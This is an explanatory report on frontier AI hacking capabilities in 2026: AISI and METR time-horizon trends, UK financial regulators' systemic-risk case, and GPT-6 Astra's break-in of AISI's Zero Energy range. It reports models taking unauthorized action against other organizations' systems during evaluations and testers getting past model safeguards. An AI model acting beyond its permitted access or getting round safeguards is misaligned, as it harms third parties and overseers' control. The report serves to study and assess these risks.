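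AISI had estimated something much narrower, the length of self-contained hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time with a small token budget. The sentence before the ministers' claim is about cyber capabilities, so a careful reader would have understood that they meant hacking, but someone who saw the claim quoted alone would have taken it to cover everything AI can do.

"Capabilities" also have no natural unit that can double. A model whose horizon goes from one hour to two has not become twice as good at hacking, and its score on a fixed set of tasks may rise by only a few points. Conversely, GPT-5.5's expert-level score was about a third higher than GPT-5.4's, but nobody could say how much longer its horizon was.

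The ministers presented a doubling time of four months as AISI's assessment, but that rate does not appear in AISI's article. AISI's published figure is 4.7 months, and four months is just outside the range it got by leaving out one model at a time. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, against 5.9 times at AISI's rate. The ministers may have rounded down, or they may have had an internal estimate that already included Mythos.

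Kendall and Jarvis also went further than AISI by using the rate as a forecast. They asked businesses to prepare for capabilities to "rapidly increase over the next year", while AISI called its exponential curve an "imperfect model" and wrote that it was not a prediction. This probably did little harm, because the precautions in the letter are worth taking at either rate, and if the July estimates are roughly right, four months was too slow. The error would matter more to someone using the figure to estimate when a particular defence will fail.

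### What METR and Epoch AI found

METR's horizons, measured mostly on software engineering, machine learning and cyber security tasks, provide a check on AISI's from a related field. METR's original data set, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In an update with more tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024, close to the 4.7 months it found from its own results.

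Adding Mythos lowered METR's figure only from 4.2 months to 4.0. This small change is weak evidence that Mythos was close to the software trend, because one extra model can't move a line through many points very far. METR also had only the early version of Mythos and, like AISI, was running short of tasks long enough to measure it. On 8 May, the day it added Mythos to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had more long tasks than AISI, 31 of eight hours or more, but had timed humans on only five of them.

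Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons they are calculated from. If testers overestimate the length of every task by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would also distort the doubling time because the error would grow with task length.

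William Fithian found a more basic problem with treating every doubling as equal. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), he recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

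If AISI's hacking tasks behave the same way, some of the rapid growth before 2026 came from models crossing this easy stretch, which includes Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. The new models' successes on tasks of eight hours or more would then be more impressive, because those tasks are well past it. But Fithian studied METR's tasks at 50% success, and nobody has published the same analysis of AISI's tasks.

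Epoch AI measured the trend with its combined index of cyber benchmarks, which doesn't rely on human completion times. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of one to five months for GPT-5.5. Neither model's interval includes zero, so both broke the trend on this measure, though GPT-5.5 did so modestly.

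Epoch AI could separate the two models because its index included newer exploit tests on which neither scored near the maximum. On several of the older tests, both scored so high that they looked equal. Epoch's estimate is therefore more useful than AISI's for judging the size of the jump, at least in exploit-writing, which most of the benchmarks measure. The index leaves out the three completions of "Cooling Tower" because AISI had not published the average number of steps.

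### Signs of a faster trend since May

By November there was more evidence that general progress had sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR used Epoch AI's general index to estimate how fast capabilities had advanced. It found that they had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers much more than hacking.

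If the general rate of progress had doubled, Mythos would look more like an early result of that acceleration than an isolated event. But the finding covers one company, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from the causes METR identified.

METR also extended its time-horizon tests in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.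 Hacking mostly doesn't depend on this kind of judgment, since a program can check whether an attack has worked, so the models' weakness in other areas gives defenders little protection.

The strongest doubts are about whether these horizons carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The comparison tested extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, and it covered research inside AI companies rather than hacking. But AISI's tasks are also tidier than real intrusions, so a model with a 14-hour horizon on them could well have a much shorter one against a defended company.

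AISI has since built harder ranges, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest of them by December, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026).

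## Why UK financial authorities treat a step change as a stability risk

Banks have dealt with hackers for decades. In the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), 82% of the 57 firms that responded put cyber-attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system. They answered in January and February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. A model that beats the trend on hacking tests does not automatically threaten that system, so the authorities had to explain why better models would make a familiar risk much worse.

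UK financial authorities make their case in three documents. The Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published a joint statement on 15 May. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) followed on 7 July, with the views of the Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. Two days later Bailey wrote to Dame Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, who had asked him about frontier AI and cyber security.

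### From longer software tasks to failures at several banks

Bailey gave the clearest version of the argument. It has four steps:

1. The best models can complete longer and more complex software tasks than before.
2. The skills this takes, such as writing code, using tools and recovering from errors, are also the skills for finding and exploiting flaws in software.
3. Banks depend on complex software, and often on the same suppliers.
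4. If attackers find and exploit flaws faster, several institutions could therefore fail at the same time.

The evidence that models can complete longer tasks is strong. The July report cites AISI's time horizons and the completion of both its cyber ranges, though GPT-5.5, Bailey's example of a step change, had finished only one. The link between coding and hacking is also well supported, since both Anthropic and AISI concluded that hacking skill came from general progress.

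The Bank was less careful about which hacking skills had improved. Its July report lists the ability to find weaknesses among the strongest recent gains, but Epoch AI had found a clear break from the trend only in writing exploits. The distinction matters to a bank because better exploits make attacks more dangerous, while more known weaknesses mainly mean more repairs.

In their joint statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury went further than Bailey, writing that the hacking abilities of current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at greater speed and lower cost. If they had AISI's difficulty levels in mind, this is fair for isolated tasks, because GPT-5.5 had solved nearly all of the practitioner-level ones. But a skilled human attacker also has to avoid detection, which AISI's ranges did not test because they had no defenders.

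The third step, about shared suppliers, makes this a problem for a central bank as well as for each firm's security team. Suppose each of ten banks has a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the outages are independent, the chance that three or more banks have one in the same year is about one in 1,200, and even then they would probably fall on different days. If every outage comes from a single supplier that all ten use, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 50. Each bank's own risk is 2% either way, so a supervisor who looked at the banks one by one would see no difference.

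An outage can do financial damage even if nobody steals anything, as Liz Oakes explained in a speech at a London banking summit in May. A bank whose systems are down may be unable to make payments or hand over collateral, the assets that secure its trades. It may then miss a margin call, a demand for more collateral. Customers and lenders who lose confidence may pull out their money, which leaves the bank less able to survive the next shock.

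Shared suppliers also make AISI's tests more relevant to banks. A large bank's network is very different from the small, undefended networks in the ranges, but some of its suppliers' networks may be similar. The July report identifies smaller shared suppliers and managed service providers, which run other firms' computer systems, as a concern. An attacker who can't get into a bank might still be able to stop it working by disabling one of these suppliers. Bailey gave no figures for how many banks share which suppliers, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effect.

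### The limits Bailey granted

In July, Bailey accepted that the danger had limits. Success in a simulation did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target. Other evidence suggested that models still struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in harder conditions. They could be expensive to run at scale, and companies restricted the most powerful ones to trusted partners.

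The evidence for unreliability is weaker than the letter suggests. The July report takes it from a METR study of whether AI agents inside the leading companies could set themselves up to run without permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could, but not robustly. The Bank acknowledged that METR had not tested hacking directly. The study was also about agents that act on their own, whereas a criminal gang can step in when its model gets stuck.

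Cost deters only some attackers. The joint statement called the models cheaper than a skilled practitioner, and Bailey called them costly at scale, but both can be true. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000, which is probably much less than a team of experts would charge for a comparable search. A hostile state could easily afford that, but a petty criminal probably wouldn't risk it on the chance of finding a bug.

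The point about restricted access fits Mythos but applies less well to GPT-5.5, which was already on general release when Bailey credited it with a step change. GPT-5.5 relied on safeguards to prevent malicious use, and AISI's testers had found a way past an earlier version of them in six hours. Bailey conceded that such safeguards "are known to not be universally reliable".

He mainly replied that nobody should assume the limits would last. He argued that models had already overcome constraints that once seemed important, companies would release them more widely, and open-weight models would eventually offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. The July report adds that the cost of running models has fallen, and attackers could steal a model or take over a trusted customer's account.

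This argument is convincing for cost and access but more speculative for stealth. AISI's ranges had no defenders, so they provide no trend in avoiding detection to extrapolate. The Bank instead infers progress in stealth indirectly, from models' rapid improvement at sustained reasoning and recovery from errors, both of which a covert attack on a defended network requires. That makes progress likely but gives little idea of when it will come.

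Events since July have weakened one of the limits. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that models took unauthorized action against other organizations' systems during security evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. Because those targets were real, the gap between simulation and reality is narrower than when Bailey wrote. The incidents still don't show that a model can break into a well-defended bank and stay hidden.

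### Harm without an attacker

Bailey also said that better models could cause disruption even if criminals never use them. If models find many software flaws, firms have to fix them, and the fixes sometimes break the software.

A patch is a change to a program that removes a flaw. Before installing one, a bank's staff have to confirm that the flaw is real, decide how serious it is, work out which systems contain it and test the fix. Then they have to install it on systems that customers are using. If the patch contains an error or clashes with another program, those systems may stop working.

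The July report gives some idea of how many vulnerabilities are involved. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. It had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers, so much of the checking and fixing still lay ahead. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually recorded fewer than five vulnerabilities a month in its own products. In May it recorded 26 and said frontier models had found most of them. Mozilla's monthly fixes to Firefox rose to about 20 times the normal number.

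This worries the Bank because more patches can cause more outages, even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose a bank installs 100 patches a month and one in a thousand causes an outage. It will have about one outage a year. At 500 patches a month, it will have about six. If staff also cut back on testing to keep up and the failure rate doubles, it will have about twelve.

The bank can't avoid this by slowing down. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to do this (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). The UK's financial regulators warned that month that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack (Financial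 News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

A failed patch at one bank is a local problem, but patch failures can become a problem for the whole financial system if many firms rush out the same fix in the same week, or if the failure is at a supplier they all use. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) calls patching a possible "source of systemic operational risk".

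This is the strongest part of the authorities' case, because it holds despite every limit that Bailey acknowledged. It doesn't depend on models being able to beat defenders, or on criminals getting access to them. It hardly depends on a step change either, because a bank still has to fix the flaws even if older models could have found many of them, as Epoch AI suspected.

### The outages of November 2026

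Between 11 and 17 November, a run of outages hit large American organizations, and many people wondered whether AI was behind them. The outages came while organizations were hurrying to patch their software. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026), apparently referring to the same flaws, reported on 22 October that security agencies were urging organizations to update immediately or take systems offline.

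The table lists the causes that the organizations or officials stated, as reported by Grantham-Philips and colleagues and by ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Date | Organization | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools, worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
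| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Communications, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours | Work to replace copper cable flooded the network with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online payments | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance, including patches for the PHP flaws |

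Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said each had a different cause. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

Only the NSA's outage clearly fits the patching argument. Clayton told Fox News that some systems had failed to "come back up" as expected after the PHP patches. Cable work grounded the flights. Microsoft's outage came from a fix, but the company didn't say what the fix was for, and it said that AI had not caused the outage. The ABC headline attributes the outages in general to the push to fix vulnerabilities, which goes further than what the people quoted in the article said. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained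 to ABC that "no one has fully explained anything".

The official statements don't count against the argument either, because the Bank had predicted more errors at many firms under the same pressure to patch, and such errors would look like separate outages with separate causes. But large organizations have outages in ordinary years too, and after the first two or three, journalists probably reported others they would normally have ignored. The officials did not provide a count of failed updates over several years, which would be a much better test than one bad week.

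JPMorgan's outage is evidence for a different part of the case, that trouble can spread between banks without an attack. A fault in JPMorgan's systems also caused delays at several other large American banks. No lasting damage has been reported.

### The committee's three scenarios

In July the Financial Policy Committee named three things that would decide whether AI helps attackers or defenders more: how much better models become at attacking, how quickly criminals and hostile states get access to them, and how quickly firms adapt. It described three possible outcomes, which it called indicative, but did not attach probabilities to them or try to predict which side would benefit more.

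| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | No rapid gains in attacking | Better, but still unable to attack well-defended targets reliably on their own | Rapid gains, including in attacking |
| Firms | Adapt quickly enough | Large firms adapt, many smaller ones lag | Adapt too slowly |
| Unfixed flaws | Roughly stable | No rapid build-up at most firms | Rise sharply |
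| Main danger | Constant patching and reliance on a few AI companies | Failure of a supplier or service that many firms share | A cyber event that disrupts payments, trading and settlement |

The best case also requires that attackers don't gain access quickly, and in the worst case they do, through leaked or open-weight models.

The best and worst cases differ in the backlog of unfixed flaws, which can grow even at a firm that is improving. A firm that learns of 500 flaws a month and fixes 500 has a stable backlog. If AI doubles the number it learns of to 1,000 and the firm increases its repairs to 750, the backlog grows by 250 a month, or 3,000 in a year. Attackers have an easier job than the firm because they need only one flaw that it has overlooked.

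The middle case best shows what the Bank feared. In it, models never become able to break into well-defended banks by themselves, and the big banks do most of what the authorities asked. Trouble still comes through a supplier that suffers an attack, shuts down as a precaution or can't restore its service. So AI could threaten the financial system even if it never beats a good security team.

Even in the best case, the committee expected firms to patch much faster and more often, which would lead to more errors. All three scenarios include this prediction, so it is the closest the report comes to a forecast.

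### What the authorities asked firms to do

The joint statement's advice is mostly ordinary security practice. The authorities ask boards to understand the risk, pay to replace outdated systems and consider insurance. Firms should limit access to their networks, keep track of the outside software they use, including open-source programs, and be able to recover quickly. They should also consider automated and AI-enabled defences. The authorities ask firms to fix flaws faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", so they were already aware in May that hurried patching is dangerous.

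Individual firms can do little about a weak supplier that they share with everyone else. For this problem, Bailey pointed to the Critical Third Party regime, which lets regulators oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to finance. In July he expected the first designations within days. He acknowledged that some important suppliers might fall below the threshold, and the smaller suppliers in the committee's middle scenario seem most likely to fall below it.

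The Bank was also considering more demanding measures. One was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm rebuilds its systems from blank machines in an isolated environment. Another was a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service while the main systems were down. Bailey presented both as possibilities for the systems that matter most to financial stability.

### What changed by November

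The next edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than in July. It attributed this to further progress in AI, especially in agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and in open-weight models. It also cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, singly and in groups. In July the committee had worried mainly about what people would do with AI and about the repairs AI would make necessary. By November it was also worried that AI systems might act against their users' wishes.

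The Bank also planned to test how the financial system would cope with AI-related disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 stress test of cyber and operational resilience will include a frontier AI scenario. In October an industry group rehearsed the loss of a global cloud computing provider, and the authorities scheduled their own exercise for December to practise responding to several AI-related incidents at once. In July the Bank had set up a forum where financial firms with access to advanced models can share what they learn with regulators and the NCSC. The forum probably includes few of the smaller firms that the July report expected to have the most trouble adapting.

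Firms largely shared the Bank's concern. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. This figure isn't comparable with the 82% who named cyber-attack at the start of the year, because the questions were different.

Other authorities reached similar conclusions. At the end of August, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors cross-border risks, and called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern". His letter isn't independent support for the Bank's view, since he also leads the Bank. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) is better evidence of agreement. It also warned in November about rising cyber threats combined with heavy reliance on a few outside providers.

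### A step change with no new expectations

The second sentence of the joint statement announces a step change, but a note at the end says that the statement "is not intended to introduce new expectations" and only reinforces existing messages. Firms might have expected the rules to change if models had changed so much.

The Bank's later actions suggest that the authorities thought the change was very large, and weren't just using a strong phrase to get the attention of boards. In its July report, the Bank told firms not to treat frontier AI as "a minor extension of the existing cyber threat". It also raised the idea of rebuilding a bank's systems from blank machines, which it probably wouldn't have done over a modest improvement.

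A better explanation is that the existing rules can require more of firms without being rewritten. Firms must prepare for "severe but plausible" disruption, but the rules don't fix what counts as plausible. Bailey wrote that frontier AI raises the bar for such scenarios. A bank that once had to plan for losing one system may now have to plan for losing several systems and a supplier on the same day. In that sense the note is a little misleading, because firms have to do more to meet the same expectations.

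Speed probably mattered too, since the authorities issued the statement less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and new rules take much longer. But by late November they had not proposed any. The Bank, its regulatory arm and the FCA were consulting on cyber risk guidance until 26 February 2027, but Business Quarter reports that the guidance explains how existing requirements apply and adds no rules.

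The authorities therefore seem to have believed in a gain large enough to change how fast and how often firms must act, but not in a new kind of threat that needed new rules. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body, read the July report the same way and told its members that the message was "not that cyber risk is new". The July report used "step change" in its stronger sense only when discussing the future. It predicted that the progress behind the hacking results would bring more "step change" moments in other fields, and it focused particularly on AI systems that make payments or trade on their own.

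It is less clear whether the existing rules go far enough. They apply to each firm separately, while the danger the committee described most carefully comes from what firms have in common. In July, Bailey was still considering whether the current recovery standard was adequate. The 2027 stress test should provide the Bank's first systematic evidence on that, more than a year after the statement that firms faced no new expectations.

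## GPT-6 Astra and the "major step change" of December 2026

AISI had already run the tests behind the next official warning when the Bank of England published its second *Financial Stability Report* of the year on 26 November. From 10 to 13 November, it tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, and the model broke in every time, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI published the results on 1 December, and the NCSC announced a "major step change" the same day. AISI had paused its riskiest tests from August to October 2026 to make them more secure, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

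### A network with no planted way in

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the design.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the company's network, which runs on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and computers. The network has three separate "forests", for corporate work, management and research. A forest is the outermost security boundary in Active Directory, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software on them tries to block attacks automatically.

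Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. It could reach the network but had no login details. AISI told the model to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering the password hash of the main administrator account, and gave it no further help. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash without learning the password.

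AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, including "The Last Ones", but left none in Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself in a network whose design had passed a security review.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
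|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault in AISI's infrastructure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Most headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long. The fastest time is still relevant because an attacker could start twelve copies at once and stop the rest when one got in. This would cost about $600 at the same hourly rate. Twelve copies would also generate much more activity, making the attack easier to detect on a monitored network.

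Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

### Why this is better evidence than April's

Mythos finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts in April, few enough that luck could explain part of its lead over the next best model. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap on Zero Energy. If GPT-5.6 Sol had only three attempts and was really as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that all three failures in the 15 runs came from Sol would be one in 455. If Sol had twelve attempts, as Astra did, the chance that every failure came from Sol would be about one in 2.7 million.

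The repeated runs also show that the Astra models are reliable on this network. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs very probably has a true success rate of at least 74%. The equivalent interval for Mythos in April was 7% to 65%. The gain doesn't seem to come only from a bigger token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have fit within the 100 million tokens AISI allowed Mythos on a much easier range.

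GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, served as a control. If AISI had made Zero Energy easy by accident, Sol should have solved it too, but it scored zero. A range without a planted route may have no way in, in which case testers could learn nothing about a model from a score of zero. The Astra models proved that Zero Energy had a way in, so Sol's zero is a real failure.

Sol is an imperfect control, though. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol is also now the name of OpenAI's cheaper line of models, so the comparison may reflect differences in size or price as well as age. AISI had not yet run other companies' models on Zero Energy, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are the first to solve it only among the three OpenAI models tested.

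Like other all-or-nothing scores, the pass counts don't show how close Sol came to succeeding. On an attack with many steps, a fairly modest gain in reliability at each step can take a model from failing every attempt to succeeding every time.

AISI's evidence of a deeper change is how the models worked. According to Zorz, when known techniques failed against hardened services, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography, operating system internals and communication protocols. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. However, models have little need to do original research on a range with a planted weakness, so the new behaviour may be partly a product of the new test. Knowing whether Sol tried the same kind of research on Zero Energy and failed,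 or never tried, would help settle this.

The models found a way into the network that AISI had not meant to leave and that specialists had missed when they reviewed the design. Reviewing a design is different from attacking the finished network, so the result doesn't show that skilled human attackers would have failed. But because AISI hadn't planted a route, the result does rule out a simpler explanation of the models' earlier successes, that they had only become good at spotting the kinds of weakness that test builders plant.

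All 23 successes also come from one network, Zero Energy, and if every run exploited the same mistake, they amount to a single discovery. They are strong evidence that the Astra models can break into that network, but they give little indication of how many similar networks the models could break into.

### No safeguards, no defenders and a head start

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled. This has little bearing on the size of the jump, since Sol's safeguards were also off and it still failed. It matters more for the risk, because an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the test. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work and extra vetting for users who want fuller access. A more permissive version is available only to approved security professionals, and OpenAI monitors their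 use. These measures probably stop casual misuse, but AISI had found ways past the safeguards of earlier models, and a patient attacker might find ways past these.

In November, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the top level on its risk scale. One criterion for that level is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack against a hardened target. AISI said its results supported the rating. Whether the results fully meet the criterion depends on what counts as hardened, because Zero Energy had good preventive security but no active defenders.

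The security software on the test machines ran automatically, and no people or AI systems were watching for an intruder or responding to one. All three models faced these conditions, so this doesn't explain why two succeeded and one failed. In a real company, though, active monitoring could make a large difference. A model that learns by experiment probably makes many failed attempts, and a competent security team would have many chances to notice them over 15 hours. A company with nobody on duty overnight would have fewer chances than a large bank. AISI wrote that its results do not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

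The setup error is harder to weigh. AISI had meant the models to break into the company's outward-facing machines first and work inwards from there. But it had misconfigured a router, which let a model fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services, including the servers that control the company's accounts, without breaking into the outer machines, though it still had no login details. AISI describes this as roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.

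The error weakens any claim that the models can get into a well-defended network from outside, because the test largely skipped that stage. It doesn't weaken the comparison between models if Sol had the same shortcut. The head start matters less for real-world risk, because many real intruders begin with a foothold, such as a stolen password, and routers in real companies also have mistakes in them. In its April conclusion about Mythos, AISI had also assumed that someone had given the model access. The next version of the range will test starting outside the network and starting inside it separately.

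Several smaller conditions also affected the difficulty. Most come from AISI's own list of limitations.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Credential Guard, which protects passwords in a Windows machine's memory, was off because it worked badly in the simulation | Easier to steal login details and move between machines |
| The software had no updates from September 2026 or later | Easier, if the models used a flaw that a later update fixes |
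| The models had no internet access | Harder, since they could not look anything up or download tools |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but less to search |
| The only goal was one administrator's password hash | No evidence about theft of data or sabotage |

The missing updates deserve more attention than they got. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy's software was at least ten weeks out of date, and suppliers were fixing flaws at record rates that autumn. The government's Cyber Essentials scheme normally gives organizations 14 days to install serious updates, so a real company in Zero Energy's condition would probably not have qualified, however good its design.

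These limits mostly leave the difference between Sol and the Astra models intact, but they reduce what it implies about real companies. Some of them, however, may have led the tests to understate what the models can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human helper could each have improved the results, and a criminal could use all three.

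### What the NCSC told organizations to do

The subtitle of Peter Haigh's post for the NCSC refers to "unrelenting progress" that changes the risk calculation for every organization. In the post, the NCSC called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The post seems to use "step change" mainly to mean a threshold crossing. Models could now find and carry out a complex attack on a network where nobody had planted a weakness, which no model had done before in AISI's tests. The result is also a large gain, from no solutions to a perfect score in about four months. It is much harder to call it a trend break, because that would require a published prediction of when a model would solve a range like this. The phrase "unrelenting progress" also suggests that the NCSC saw the result as the latest in a series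 of advances.

The NCSC cautioned that the test results were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", but it also went beyond AISI's evidence in three places.

It said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or of the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard for essential services. The reasoning is presumably that a model that can compromise a carefully designed network can also compromise a poorly secured one. This is sensible for companies that run their own Windows networks, but less certain for the many that rely on cloud services for logins and security, because Zero Energy did not include those services. The claim is also hard to prove wrong, since "a proportion" could mean 2% or 60%.

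The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable. AISI's Zero Energy results provide no evidence on this, because nobody in the test was trying to detect anything. The NCSC may well be right, since it has experience of real intrusions that AISI lacks, but detection helps only if someone responds before the attacker has finished.

Finally, it expected models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027. That forecast is based on AISI's separate estimates of how far such models trail the best ones. It matters because safeguards and customer vetting offer little protection once an attacker can run the model privately.

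The NCSC told organizations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, and that they might need to look again at risks they had once accepted. Its practical advice had three parts:

- Reduce the number of systems that the internet can reach, put many of the rest behind a login service or private network, and patch those that remain "within hours (rather than days)".
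- Replace or disconnect old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside them.
- Strengthen everything else, with passkeys or a second login step, tested backups, rehearsals for an incident and the removal of unsupported software.

The most urgent advice concerns the internet-facing edge of a network, which the router error let the models bypass. Zero Energy therefore provides almost no evidence about how well a strong edge would withstand an attack. The result still supports the advice, because if a model that gets inside can take over the research division in 15 hours, it becomes more valuable to keep it out and to be able to isolate a system quickly when someone gets in.

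Patching within hours is the most demanding request. It also makes the problem that worried the Bank of England worse, since a firm that installs updates within hours has little time to test them. Risking a failed update on an exposed web server may be worthwhile to shut out an attacker, but a bank could not take that risk with its payment systems. The NCSC limited the request to the internet-connected edge, which avoids the most serious conflicts between speed and testing.

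The NCSC acknowledged that none of the measures are new. Like the ministers in April and the financial authorities in May, it described a dramatic change in AI and told organizations to take familiar steps faster.

### What changed in a month

A month earlier, the NCSC had published its main assessment of AI and hacking, which covers the period to 2028, alongside its annual review. In the review, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) described AI as "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

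Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, used stronger language when he launched the review on 3 November, warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). But he said the danger came from old weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than from AI having "invented new ways to attack us". The NCSC's news release, *Cyber chief*, warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

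In November, the NCSC mainly expected AI to make familiar attacks faster and more common, which would leave an organization that has done the basics well fairly safe. The December post added the possibility that AI could work out a new attack on a network without an obvious weakness, in which case even that organization might not be safe. Zero Energy is a poor example of this, because it had missing updates and a misconfigured router.

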